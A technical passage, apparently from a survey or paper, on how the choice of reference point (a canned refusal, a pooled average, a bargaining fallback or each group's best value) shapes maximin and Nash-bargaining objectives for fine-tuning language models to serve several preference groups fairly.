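Wang and colleagues point out that the choice of reference acts like the weights in an ordinary sum of rewards. A lower reference for one reward puts more responses on the flat part of its curve, so training concentrates on the other reward. For picking the best of several sampled responses, equal weights on the raw rewards had worked best, so they set both references at the median. For reinforcement learning, a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness had worked best, so they raised the helpfulness reference to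 the 75th percentile.

Developers can reasonably decide that helpfulness should count for more in their product. Raising one group's reference in the same way would make that group's preferences count for more, which a better overall benchmark score would not justify. Using the same reference response for every group prevents this tuning, but the choice of response still affects the balance between groups. The table shows the transformed sum for the two answers on the example's frontier.

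| Reference response | Chance that both prefer P | Chance that both prefer Q | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, the refusal | 0.880 | 0.875 | P |
| S, the current answer | 0.676 | 0.839 | Q |

The raw sum favours Q by 1.5 units regardless of the reference. When the reference is so good that every response falls far below it, log σ(t) is close to t, so the transformed sum approaches the raw sum. When the reference is very poor, log σ(t) is close to −e^(−t), and the group with the smallest lead over the reference dominates the sum. The rule then behaves like a softened maximin on each response. The developer's choice of reference therefore affects how much priority the worst-off group gets, as well as where each group's zero lies.

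### When the reference response misleads

The anchor is only as accurate as the reward model's score for one response. If group B's reward model scores the refusal 1 unit too low, every policy looks 1 unit better for B than it should. In the example, this lowers the probability of P from 1 to 0.8, and an error of 2 units lowers it to 0.4. Errors that vary randomly between prompts tend to average out, but a canned refusal is nearly the same text every time, so its errors may well have the same sign on most prompts.

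Such errors are likely if the training comparisons contained few refusals. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size on the same data, changing only the random seeds. On held-out data like the training data, the models' accuracies had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But two models with different pretraining seeds picked a different best response out of 16 more than half the time, and they disagreed more as fine-tuning moved the policy away from the training data. The tests didn't involve refusals, so this evidence is indirect. An obvious precaution is to have each group's annotators compare the reference response with other responses.

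Even then, a reference that almost everybody rejects makes a poor zero point. A response that beats the refusal 99 per cent of the time is 4.6 units above it, and one that beats it 99.9 per cent of the time is 6.9 units above. That difference of 2.3 units depends on nine choices in a thousand. In the example, changing δ by 2.5 units is enough to move the policy from always P to always Q, so a few careless choices by one group's annotators could largely determine the balance between the groups. Wang and colleagues advise setting the reference where the reward model still makes meaningful predictions. For groups, this means using a response that each group sometimes prefers.

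A third problem arises when the reference response suits one group better. Suppose group A liked the refusal as much as the current answer, so its reward for R was 2 instead of 0, and nothing else changed. A's anchor rises to 2, and the probability of P falls from 1 to 0.4. On the scale of the first table, A's value rises from 3 to 4.2 and B's falls from 2.5 to 2.2. A gets a better model because it likes an answer that the model never gives. Annotators who understood the procedure could exploit this by overrating refusals. We also cannot tell from the comparisons whether the groups really are equally well off with a refusal.

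### The outside option in economics

Economists who infer preferences from purchases also have a free constant to set. They often include the option of buying nothing, which they call the outside option, and set its utility to zero. A product with a utility of 2 is then 2 units better than buying nothing.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as one case of a general rule. They want to learn a reward function from an expert's behaviour in one environment and use it in another, as when a developer films drivers on a test track and trains a car for city streets. Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. To pick one, they choose an anchor policy μ and require that the average reward under μ equal a fixed function g. In the notation used here,

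Σ_y μ(y|x)·r(x,y) = g(x).

Suppose g = 0. If μ puts all its probability on a single response, this is the same as subtracting the reward of that reference response. If μ is spread evenly over several responses, their rewards add up to zero.

Hao and colleagues apply the rule to one expert's reward function, where it only selects one of many equivalent descriptions. Economists can likewise set the value of buying nothing to zero for every shopper, since any other constant would predict the same purchases. This convention doesn't imply that shoppers with full and empty pantries are equally well off if they buy nothing. A developer who uses the refusal as the zero in a maximin objective does in effect assume that a refusal leaves the groups equally well off, because the objective compares how far each group's reward is from that zero.

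### Centring on an average

The second mechanism replaces the score of a single reference response with an average over many responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives an early example. Because comparisons don't determine the reward's absolute level, the developers added a constant to the reward model so that answers written by their human labellers scored 0 on average. They did this before reinforcement learning and used only one reward function, so the constant did not affect the optimal policy.

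This correction subtracts a single number, so C(x) can still vary between prompts. For group k, it removes the offset c_k only if C_k(x) has the same average over the labellers' prompts as over the prompts used to compute J_k.

Eisenstein and colleagues build the centring into reward model training. For each pair in the data, with y+ the preferred response and y− the other, they add a penalty to the training loss:

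−log σ(r(x,y+) − r(x,y−)) + η·(r(x,y+) + r(x,y−))².

Here η is a small positive number. The first term depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so it does not affect their level. The second is smallest when the two rewards add to zero. If a prompt has only one pair and the responses differ by 3 units, the penalty is smaller for rewards of 1.5 and −1.5 than for 101.5 and 98.5. Even a tiny η is enough, because no other term depends on the level. With several pairs per prompt, the penalty centres the rewards so that their average is zero, with each response weighted by the number of pairs it appears in.

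They needed this centring to combine an ensemble of reward models that all estimate the same reward function, because the minimum over uncentred models is "meaningless". With centred models, the minimum did worse than the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, also tried the minimum, with better results. They trained five reward models and gave each answer the lowest of its five scores. This has the same form as maximin, but with reward models in place of groups and the minimum taken for each answer instead of over average values. They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons. When they picked the best of many sampled answers, all their ensemble methods improved the final score by up to about 75 per cent over the average single model, and they saw no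 sign of reward model errors being exploited when they used the minimum. Reinforcement learning with the minimum needed a KL coefficient of only 0.01 to avoid such exploitation, compared with 0.2 for a single reward model.

Coste and colleagues don't mention centring when they describe how they built their ensemble. If one model's scores had been far below the others', the minimum would always have come from that model, and the ensemble would have been no better than a single model. Their results suggest that this didn't happen. The five models started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data, so their offsets may have been similar. Reward models for different groups train on different choices, so their offsets can differ more.

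*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses the same penalty in estimating reward uncertainty, which helps it choose which pairs of responses to send for annotation. The method trains several small reward models on top of one frozen language model and treats the standard deviation of their scores as a measure of reward uncertainty. Without the penalty, the models' scores could come to differ by arbitrary constants, and the standard deviation would partly reflect those constants.

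### Several estimates of one reward, or several groups' rewards

Centring corrects the scores when the reward models all estimate the same thing. Each model's average score over a pool of responses can be written as v_k + c_k, where v_k is the correct average and c_k is the model's offset. In an ensemble, v_k is the same for every model, so any difference between their averages is an error, and subtracting each model's average removes it.

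The average level v_k can differ between groups. One group may find most of the pool acceptable while another finds most of it useless or offensive. Centring removes the offsets, but it also sets every group's average level to zero, which assumes that the groups are equally well off, on average, with the responses in the pool. Comparisons can't support this assumption, because they contain no information about v_k. The assumption is an ethical judgement about how to compare the groups, even if the developer adopts it as a routine training step.

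Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, centre rewards separately for each group. Standard group relative policy optimisation samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the sample's average reward from each reward, and divides by the sample's standard deviation. Their method, P-GRPO, instead uses the average and standard deviation of all earlier rewards for users with similar preferences. In their illustration, a majority has an average reward of about 0.8 and a minority of about 0.3. They say some preferences are easier to satisfy than others and argue that separate baselines give each group a fair learning signal.

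On a film recommendation task, P-GRPO raised accuracy from 71.9 to 75.7 per cent and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served user groups from 12.5 to 11.3 percentage points. Centring is fairly harmless in this method because the model receives each user's preferences as input, and subtracting a constant from a group's rewards doesn't change the average direction of the updates. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes how strongly each group affects the updates.

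Subtracting each group's average would do more harm in a maximin objective, because it would remove the gap that the objective is meant to detect. P-GRPO's rewards come from shared measures, such as whether the model predicted the right film, so a gap between 0.8 and 0.3 means that the model serves the minority worse. With rewards learned from comparisons, a low average may come from poor service, a group that is hard to please, or an arbitrary offset. Centring removes all three, and the developer can't tell how much each contributed.

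### How the pool of responses changes the result

The average also depends on which responses go into it. In the example, averaging over all four answers gives anchors of 2.5 for A and 1.125 for B. The difference is 1.375, so the probability of P is (3 − 1.375)/2.5 = 0.65. The table repeats the calculation for other pools of answers.

| Pool | A's anchor | B's anchor | Probability of P |
|---|---|---|---|
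| R, S, P and Q | 2.5 | 1.125 | 0.65 |
| S, P and Q | 3.33 | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| R, S, P, Q and a paraphrase of P | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.72 |
| R, S, P, Q and a paraphrase of Q | 3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |

Dropping refusals from the pool lowers the probability of P from 0.65 to 0.47, even though the maximin policy never refuses. Leaving out R raises both groups' averages, but A's by more, because A rates the remaining answers further above a refusal than B does. A then looks worse off, and the policy moves towards Q. Developers often filter refusals out of their data for reasons unrelated to fairness.

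Adding a paraphrase also changes the result, even though it adds no new option for the model. A sampling procedure that produces many near-copies of one answer gives that answer extra weight in the anchor. The two anchors differ by the pool average of r_A − r_B, where r_A − r_B is 0 for R, 2 for S, 0.5 for P and 3 for Q. By changing how often each answer appears, a developer can get any probability of P from 0 to 1.

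The pool may also differ between groups. This is easy to overlook when using the penalty on pairs, which centres each group's reward model on the responses its own annotators compared. Suppose A's comparisons contain no refusals and B's contain all four answers equally often. The anchors are then 3.33 for A and 1.125 for B, and the probability of P is 0.32. If instead B's comparisons contain no refusals and A's contain all four answers equally often, the anchors are 2.5 for A and 1.5 for B, and the probability is 0.8. A developer who relies on the penalty should therefore give every group the same pairs, or recentre all the reward models afterwards on one shared pool.

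An average has an advantage over a single reference response because each score affects it less. Suppose B came to dislike refusals and its reward for R fell from 0 to −4. With R as the reference response, B's anchor would fall by 4 and the policy would switch from always P to always Q. With the average of all four answers, B's anchor would fall by 1 and the probability of P would fall from 0.65 to 0.25. Averaging also limits the effect of a badly estimated score. But it makes the zero point harder to interpret, since no user ever receives the average of a pool.

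A percentile, such as the one Wang, Nagpal and colleagues use for helpfulness, also depends on the pool. Applied to groups, it would set each group's zero at the reward that 15 per cent of the sampled responses exceed for that group. B's stronger dislike of refusals would not affect this zero, because the percentile ignores how bad the worst responses are. But the method still treats groups as equally well off when each gets a response at the same rank in its own ordering.

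### Fixed and moving averages

If the pool consists of the model's own responses, the developer must decide when to sample them. Recomputing the average throughout training would defeat a maximin objective, because each group's anchor would equal its current value J_k(π). Every anchored value would then be zero, and no group would count as worst off. A running average over past responses, as in P-GRPO, would measure how much each group has gained recently. A group that the model already served well could then look worst off because its value had stopped rising.

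Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, fix the average in advance for a different reason. They train a medical question-answering model on many rewards at once, including learned scores for correctness and simple checks of formatting. Early in training the policy changes quickly, and normalising each reward by its latest average made the target unstable. Their method, reference-frozen normalisation, samples responses from the model before reinforcement learning and records the mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k of each reward. It then uses

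(r_k(x,y) − μ_k)/σ_k

for the whole of training, and cuts off extreme values, for example at 5 and −5.

Dividing by σ_k helps when one reward is a yes-or-no check and another is a log-odds score. With groups, it would also replace the shared Bradley-Terry unit, on the assumption that the typical spread of rewards in the pool matters equally to everyone. This would magnify small differences for a group that cared little about any of the responses. In the example, after centring each group's rewards on their average over the four answers, dividing by their standard deviation lowers the probability of P from 0.65 to 0.40.

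The frozen mean can be subtracted without the division. For groups, μ_k would be the value that the reference policy gives group k, so a maximin objective would protect the group that gains least from fine-tuning.

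## Measuring gains from a fallback outcome, as in bargaining

Economists have studied objectives of this kind in bargaining theory since 1950. A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every combination of values (u_1, …, u_K) that K parties could reach by agreement. The disagreement point d = (d_1, …, d_K) gives the value each party gets if they fail to agree.

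In fine-tuning, the parties are the groups, and the feasible set contains the group values of every available policy. The theory usually requires this set to be convex, meaning that any average of two feasible combinations is also feasible. The set is convex because a developer can randomise between any two policies.

### Two ways to divide the gains

Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), imagined two people who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. His solution maximises the product of their gains,

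(u_1 − d_1)·(u_2 − d_2),

over the feasible outcomes that leave neither person below the disagreement point. With more parties, the product has more factors. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, lists the four axioms that only this solution satisfies:

- Pareto efficiency: no feasible outcome is better for one party without being worse for another.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from every party's side, all parties gain equally.
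- Invariance: changing one party's zero point or unit doesn't change which outcome the rule picks.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing outcomes that the rule didn't pick doesn't change its choice, as long as the disagreement point stays the same.

Ehud Kalai's egalitarian solution, from 1977, maximises the smallest gain, min_k (u_k − d_k). It keeps symmetry but requires only weak Pareto optimality. It replaces Nash's other two axioms with monotonicity, which means that nobody ends up worse off if new outcomes become available and the disagreement point stays the same. When parties can always give up some of their value, the egalitarian solution is the only rule based on gains that satisfies all three conditions.

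Nash's solution violates monotonicity. Suppose the available policies give groups A and B gains of (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) or (0, 1), or any mixture of these. Nash's solution and the egalitarian solution both give each group 0.75. A new training method then adds a policy with gains of (1, 0.7). Nash's solution switches to this policy because its product of gains, 0.7, is the largest, and B loses 0.05 although every earlier policy is still available. The egalitarian solution mixes the new policy with (0, 1), and both groups gain about 0.77. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives a third solution, which equalises relative gains and is covered in the next section.

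### Why the fallback has to be an outcome

Suppose we replace group k's reward function r_k with a_k·r_k + c_k, where a_k is positive. The group's value changes in the same way under every policy, including the fallback, so its gain becomes

(a_k·J_k(π) + c_k) − (a_k·d_k + c_k) = a_k·(J_k(π) − d_k).

As with the earlier anchors, the offset cancels because d_k contains it too. A fixed number such as 0 or −3 doesn't change with c_k, so subtracting it leaves the offset in place.

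*GTAlign* (2025) trains an assistant to maximise the product of a user welfare score and a model welfare score. It subtracts no disagreement point, so the implicit fallback is fixed at zero. Zero has a definite meaning here because the scores combine measured quantities, such as answer quality and cost, with weights chosen before training.

Once we measure each group's gain from the fallback outcome, only the units a_k can still differ between groups. Changing these units multiplies Nash's product by the same number, a_1·a_2·…·a_K, for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. Nash's solution therefore requires no comparison between groups. The egalitarian solution compares one group's gain with another's, so it requires a common unit, but no common zero beyond the fallback outcome.

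Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, give a two-player game in which tripling one player's payoffs doesn't change how either player should play. But it changes the ratio of the best total payoff to the equilibrium total from 3/2 to 13/8, while the same ratio for Nash products stays at 9/4. They also use classical results to explain when outcomes must be ranked by a weighted product of gains. This holds for any continuous rule that favours improvements for everyone, provided that zeros and units both vary freely and the ranking of two outcomes may depend on one baseline outcome but no others.

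The KL penalty can undo this invariance. If a developer subtracts β·KL from each group's value, the penalty is in that group's reward units, so doubling the group's rewards would change the result. To avoid this, the developer can limit the KL divergence directly or subtract the penalty from the logarithm of the whole product.

### Taking the reference policy as the fallback

If the developer doesn't fine-tune the model, the reference policy remains, so an obvious fallback is d_k = J_k(π_ref). The egalitarian objective with a KL penalty is then

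maximise over π: F(π) = min_k [J_k(π) − J_k(π_ref)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The developer can estimate d_k without new annotations by using the frozen mean μ_k from the previous section, computed from several sampled responses per prompt. If the developer also stores each prompt's average and subtracts it whenever that prompt appears in training, C_k(x) cancels exactly.

Suppose a group's gain has a standard deviation of 2 units across prompts. With 1,600 prompts, the standard error of its average gain is 2/√1600 = 0.05. More training doesn't correct an error in the estimate of d_k, because every update uses the same estimate. If the estimate is 0.05 too low, the group looks 0.05 better off than it is at every update.

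This fallback has an advantage over a canned refusal. The reward models are usually trained on pairs of responses from the reference policy, so they should score its responses fairly accurately.

In the running example, suppose the reference policy always gives the current answer S, and ignore the KL penalty. Under the egalitarian solution, the fine-tuned policy gives P 40 per cent of the time and each group gains 2.2, while under Nash's solution it always gives Q and the groups gain 3 and 2.

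### Why no group ends below the reference policy

The reference policy scores exactly zero on this objective, because every gain is zero and so is the KL divergence. Let π* be the policy that maximises F. Then F(π*) ≥ F(π_ref) = 0, and rearranging gives

min_k [J_k(π*) − J_k(π_ref)] ≥ β·KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≥ 0.

Every group therefore gains at least β times the KL divergence. If π* differs from the reference policy, the divergence is positive and every group strictly gains. Maximizing the sum of gains can leave a group worse off, since gains of 5 and −1 have a larger sum than gains of 1 and 1.

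Training moves the policy if some policy π' is strictly better for every group and uses only responses that the reference policy can give. Mixing π' into the reference policy with a small probability ε gives each group a gain proportional to ε, while the KL divergence is roughly proportional to ε². For small enough ε, the gains outweigh the penalty, so the mixture scores above zero.

If no available policy is strictly better than the reference policy for every group, π* is the reference policy. So if the reference policy already serves one group as well as possible, fine-tuning changes nothing, however much the other groups would gain from a different policy.

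*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tested a similar veto with language models as negotiators. One model played three representatives, each seeking the best payoff for its own group, and each group received a fallback payoff if a vote failed. With GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, all at one group's expense. Only two passed under a unanimity rule, and both helped every group.

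Ali then ran 60 games with Qwen3-Next-80B under the unanimity rule. Two of the four plans in each game helped everyone, but the proposer offered one of them in only 6 games. When the proposer also saw how many groups each plan would help, it offered one in 31 games. Representatives vetoed all 83 offers that would have reduced their group's points and approved all 37 that helped everyone. The missed agreements came from poor proposals, which an optimiser can avoid if it searches the feasible set well enough.

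The guarantee holds for any policy with F(π) ≥ 0, not only the exact optimum, so a developer can check the final model on new prompts. If every estimated gain is within e of its true value, a model that passes this check leaves no group more than e below the reference policy. But a larger sample can't correct errors in the reward models. And since J_k is an average, some members of a group may still get worse answers than before.

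### Nash weights and gains near zero

When all gains are positive, maximising their product is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. The derivative of log(J_k(π) − d_k) is the derivative of J_k(π) divided by the gain. Nash's solution therefore trains on a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with weights

w_k = 1/(J_k(π) − d_k)

that the developer recalculates as the policy changes. A group with a gain of 0.5 gets a weight of 2, and a group with a gain of 4 gets a weight of 0.25. *Nash Gradient Aggregation as Risk Budgeting* (2026) generalises the weight to b_k/(J_k(π) − d_k), where b_k is a budget that the developer sets for each party.

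If groups have equal budgets and the KL penalty has coefficient λ, the objective is Σ_k log(J_k(π) − d_k) − λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref). The optimal policy multiplies π_ref(y|x) by exp(Σ_k w_k·r_k(x,y)/λ), where w_k is group k's weight, and rescales the results. The penalised maximin policy has the same form. Doubling a group's rewards doubles its gain and halves its weight, so the policy doesn't change.

Training on this objective can't start from the reference policy, because every gain is zero there, which makes the logarithms undefined and the weights infinite. Maximizing the product directly doesn't help, because each term of its derivative contains another group's gain, which is also zero. A developer could instead train on the egalitarian objective until every group has a clear gain, then switch.

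Small gains cause trouble later too. An estimated gain of 0.1 gives a weight of 10, but if the estimate is 0.05 too high, the weight should be 20. The KL penalty doesn't limit the damage when all the available gains are small. At the optimum each group's weight times its gain is 1, so these products add up to the number of groups, K. Substituting this into the formula for π gives

KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π) = K/λ.

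The policy therefore moves equally far from the reference policy whether the groups can gain a lot or almost nothing. If the measured gains are mostly noise, training fits the policy to that noise.

Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2026), in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, avoid infinite weights by replacing each gain g with

softplus(g) = log(1 + e^(κg))/κ,

which is close to g for large gains and stays positive for negative ones. They also add a tiny constant inside the logarithm. At the κ of 5 that they use, a party with no gain has a weight of about 3.6. This makes training possible from the fallback, but it also allows parties to end below it. As a party falls below its fallback, its weight first rises towards 5. Once its softplus value is much smaller than the added constant, the weight drops towards zero, and training effectively ignores the party.

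### Disagreement points in recent alignment research

Garrido-Merchán observes that designers must choose a disagreement point but usually leave it implicit. Several alignment papers from 2025 and 2026 do specify one, though the bargaining parties in them are usually training objectives rather than groups of people.

One explicit choice of fallback is to leave the parameters unchanged, as in Nash-MTL, a 2022 method by Navon and colleagues for training one model on several tasks. The method treats the choice of each parameter update v as a bargaining problem between the tasks. If g_i is the direction that improves task i fastest, a small update gives that task a gain of about g_i·v, and making no update gives every task a gain of zero. The method limits the length of the update and picks the one that maximises the product of the gains. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash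 Bargaining* (2025) uses the same fallback when merging the specialised subnetworks of a model.

In Nash-MTL, the fallback for each update is the model's current parameters, so no task can lose any of its earlier gains, even if a temporary loss would lead to a better result for every task. A fallback fixed at the reference policy allows such losses, because only the final gains count.

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) tested Nash-MTL and eight other methods by training language models to answer mathematics questions accurately, concisely and clearly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, Nash-MTL improved conciseness and clarity, but accuracy fell from its peak. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, all three improved. A gain on every objective is guaranteed in theory only for very small steps with exact gradients, so noise or larger steps could explain the fall.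 A fixed fallback would protect only the starting level of accuracy, and accuracy can fall from its peak without falling below that level.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that methods avoiding every conflict between objectives often stall at a poor compromise. They treat objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness as players, and reduce the penalty for hurting one when the others gain enough. On Llama-3.1-8B, a judge model gave their method the highest average score, 7.49 against 7.13 for the next best. But the method has no disagreement point, so an objective could finish below its starting level.

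Foglia and colleagues compute their disagreement point, or fallback, by dividing a network's parameters into blocks, training each block to reduce only its own loss, and taking the losses at the resulting equilibrium. They tested this on networks that solve a differential equation and on a generative network. For groups of people, there is no obvious way to decide which parameters each group should control.

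*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats the sentences of a response as parties bargaining over shares of its reward. The method maximises the sum of their log utilities without subtracting a disagreement point, so zero is again the implicit fallback. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't affect these utilities, because the method derives them from how much the reward changes when a sentence is replaced.

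Language models can also simulate bargaining from a prompt. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt for a language model to list the stakeholders and their options, then simulate a negotiation for mutual benefit. Those steps don't specify what happens if the negotiation fails, so the model has to assume a fallback outcome.

Some work outside language modelling is more explicit. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) gives each party to a decision, such as the bank, the applicant and the regulator in a loan decision, its own disagreement payoff. It then compares relative gains, as *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) does.

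### Does a status-quo fallback preserve disadvantage?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls rejected bargaining as a basis for justice. He discussed Richard Braithwaite's example of a trumpeter and a pianist who both want to practise in the evenings. The trumpeter would rather both play at once than neither play, while the pianist prefers silence. The trumpeter therefore has less to fear from disagreement, and the bargaining solution gives him more of the evenings. Rawls answered that a person's power to threaten others doesn't justify a larger share.

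Amartya Sen raised a related objection to Nash's solution in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). Workers who would otherwise starve may accept terrible wages. Bargaining theory may predict this agreement correctly, but that doesn't make it a good outcome.

A simple calculation shows the same problem in fine-tuning. Suppose two groups' values can add up to at most s, and the developer can divide this total between them in any way. Both solutions give each group its fallback plus half of what remains:

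J_A = d_A + (s − d_A − d_B)/2

J_B = d_B + (s − d_A − d_B)/2

Subtracting gives J_A − J_B = d_A − d_B. If the reference policy serves A better than B, A keeps its whole lead.

Reference policies may well favour some groups. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that supervised fine-tuning on example conversations tends to overfit to majority behaviour, and the reference policy may inherit this bias.

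Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) point out in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that a well-served group may also have little left to gain, which helps it in bargaining. Suppose a developer can choose between gains of 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, or 0.4 for A and 5 for B. The egalitarian solution is the first pair, so B gives up 4.5 units for A to gain 0.1. Nash's solution is the second, because the product of the gains is 2 instead of 0.25.

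Defenders of using the reference policy as the fallback can reply that people have a legitimate complaint if a developer makes their model worse. This is a good reason to protect the value each group gets from a model it already uses, but the reference policy is often an intermediate version that no user has seen. A previously released model would then be a better fallback, and the developer could estimate its group values in the same way.

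Another reply is that the developer can't tell from comparisons whether A had a lead, because d_A − d_B contains the difference between the two groups' offsets. Anyone who objects that the reference policy favours A needs other evidence, such as how often each group completes its tasks. With such evidence, the developer could raise B's anchor to compensate. If the evidence fully established the groups' levels, the developer could compare those directly and wouldn't need a fallback.

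Nash's assumption of equal bargaining skill doesn't remove Rawls's objection, because equally skilled people can still have unequal fallbacks. Developers also can't defend Nash's solution as a prediction of what the groups would agree to, because the groups don't negotiate. The developer chooses the fallback and has to justify that choice.

The dialogue paper's remedy is to give majority and minority users separate reference models for the KL penalty, while training a single policy that adapts to each user. A developer could also use these models as fallbacks, which should raise the minority's d_k. But a policy that can't adapt to its users may be unable to match both fallbacks at once. In that case, every available policy would give at least one group a negative gain, so Nash's solution would be undefined and the proof that no group loses would fail.

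### Other fallbacks

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use bargaining theory to ask how people should act when they are unsure which moral theory is right, treating the theories as bargainers. Since moral theories don't actually negotiate, no fact determines the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the bargainers fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore treat it as something to choose for its results, and they suggest several candidates.

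One possible fallback is doing nothing, which for a language model might mean refusing every request. Most policies improve on constant refusal for every group, so this fallback rules out few policies. A group could lose most of the reward it had under the reference policy and still show a gain.

Another candidate for the fallback is the worst value each party could get. A language model can produce endless gibberish or abuse, so this value would depend on scores for text on which the reward model is unreliable. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider using the worst value on the frontier. With two groups, each group's fallback is then its value under the other's favourite policy. There may be no single policy that gives both groups their fallback values, but the offsets still cancel because each value comes from an actual policy.

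A random dictator chooses one group by lottery and gives it its favourite policy. If group j wins with probability p_j and its favourite policy is π_j, group k's fallback is

d_k = Σ_j p_j·J_k(π_j).

The offset cancels because the probabilities add up to 1. Without a KL penalty, this fallback doesn't depend on the reference policy, and the egalitarian solution guarantees every group at least its expected value under the lottery. With a KL penalty measured from the reference policy, the lottery scores below zero, so the guarantee is weaker.

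Both parties can sometimes do better than the lottery by compromising. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, three options give two parties values of (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). An equal lottery between the parties' favourites gives each an expected 0.5, so both prefer the middle option. Without the middle option, neither party can do better than the lottery without the other doing worse, so they have nothing to bargain over. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also prove that with only two options and each party's worst value as the fallback, Nash's solution is the same as the lottery.

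To calculate this fallback, the developer must train a separate policy for each group and choose the probability assigned to each policy. Equal probabilities give a tiny group as much influence as a large one. If the probabilities are proportional to group size, a group with 90 per cent of the users gets a fallback close to its favourite policy.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also use such probabilities as exponents in Nash's product, so that more credible theories count for more:

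(J_1(π) − d_1)^(p_1)·(J_2(π) − d_2)^(p_2)·…

Splitting a group into two identical groups, and dividing its exponent between them, doesn't change the weighted product, because x^α·x^β = x^(α+β). This would suit preference fine-tuning, where the developer often decides how many groups to form. The ordinary product would count the split group twice. The egalitarian solution isn't affected by duplicates, but it doesn't account for group size.

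Shilov and colleagues mention a minimum level of service as another possible reference for road traffic. A developer could adapt this by writing answers that only just meet a published standard, then using each group's average reward for those answers as that group's fallback.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one way of maximising a probability-weighted sum of the theories' values. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves open which is better. The competing approach sets each theory's unit from the structure of its own values. Unlike Nash's solution, a sum needs comparable units but no disagreement point.

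## Measuring each group from the best it could get

Gains show how far fine-tuning has raised each group above a fallback. A developer can instead measure how far each group falls short of the best policy it could have had to itself. This shortfall is the group's regret:

regret_k(π) = M_k − J_k(π),

where M_k is the largest value that any available policy gives group k. The offset c_k cancels, as it does from gains, because it raises M_k and J_k(π) equally.

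Minimising the largest regret is the same as a maximin objective with the anchor b_k = M_k. Lahiri (1989) proposed a bargaining solution of this kind in *Egalitarian Departures from the Ideal Point*. The ideal point gives every party its best value, which usually no single outcome can do. An arbitrator chooses the outcome on the frontier where every party falls short of its best value by the same amount.

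In the four-answer example, A's best value is 5, from always giving Q, and B's is 2.5, from always giving P. Under the current answer S, A's regret is 3 and B's is 2.5, so A counts as worst off, whereas B did when rewards were measured from a refusal. The earlier formula now gives p = (3 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.2, and each group ends up 0.4 short of its best.

The "alignment gap" in Chakraborty and colleagues' theory is a regret that includes the KL penalty. A developer could make MaxMin-RLHF train on this gap instead of raw group values by changing only the step that picks a group, but would also need an estimate of each M_k.

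As noted earlier, group k's penalised regret is β·KL(π ‖ π_k), where π_k is the best policy for that group alone. The developer can calculate this from the two models' output probabilities, without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation could supply each π_k, which implies a reward of β·log(π_k/π_ref). With these rewards and a KL penalty, each group's score is −β·KL(π ‖ π_k), which is zero when π = π_k, so the maximin objective minimises the largest penalised regret. In the earlier penalised example, with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives P and Q equally often, p is about 0.34 and each group's regret is about 0.16.

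Regret can also measure the reward a group loses while it is still learning which option is best. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (Blanchard and Goyal, 2025) studies groups that repeatedly choose among options with unknown rewards and share what they learn. Each group's regret is its total shortfall from the best option open to it. If all groups have the same options, sharing divides the worst-case regret by roughly the square root of the number of groups. Every group in that problem can eventually settle on its own best option, but groups that share one language model can't, so some regret remains however much data they pool.

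### The cost and bias of estimating the best value

With K groups, the developer has to train K extra models before training the shared one. The estimates of M_k are also likely to be too high, because training a policy for one group favours responses that the group's reward model overrates. In a controlled 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, the reward used for training kept rising as the policy moved away from the initial model, while a more reliable "gold" reward peaked and then fell (summarised in Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

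The shared policy's value J_k(π) may also be too high, but probably by less, because training for several groups exploits any one reward model less. This difference in error makes the group look worse off than it is. In the example, overestimating B's best value by 0.5 raises the probability of P from 0.2 to 0.4, and overestimating A's by 0.5 lowers it to 0.

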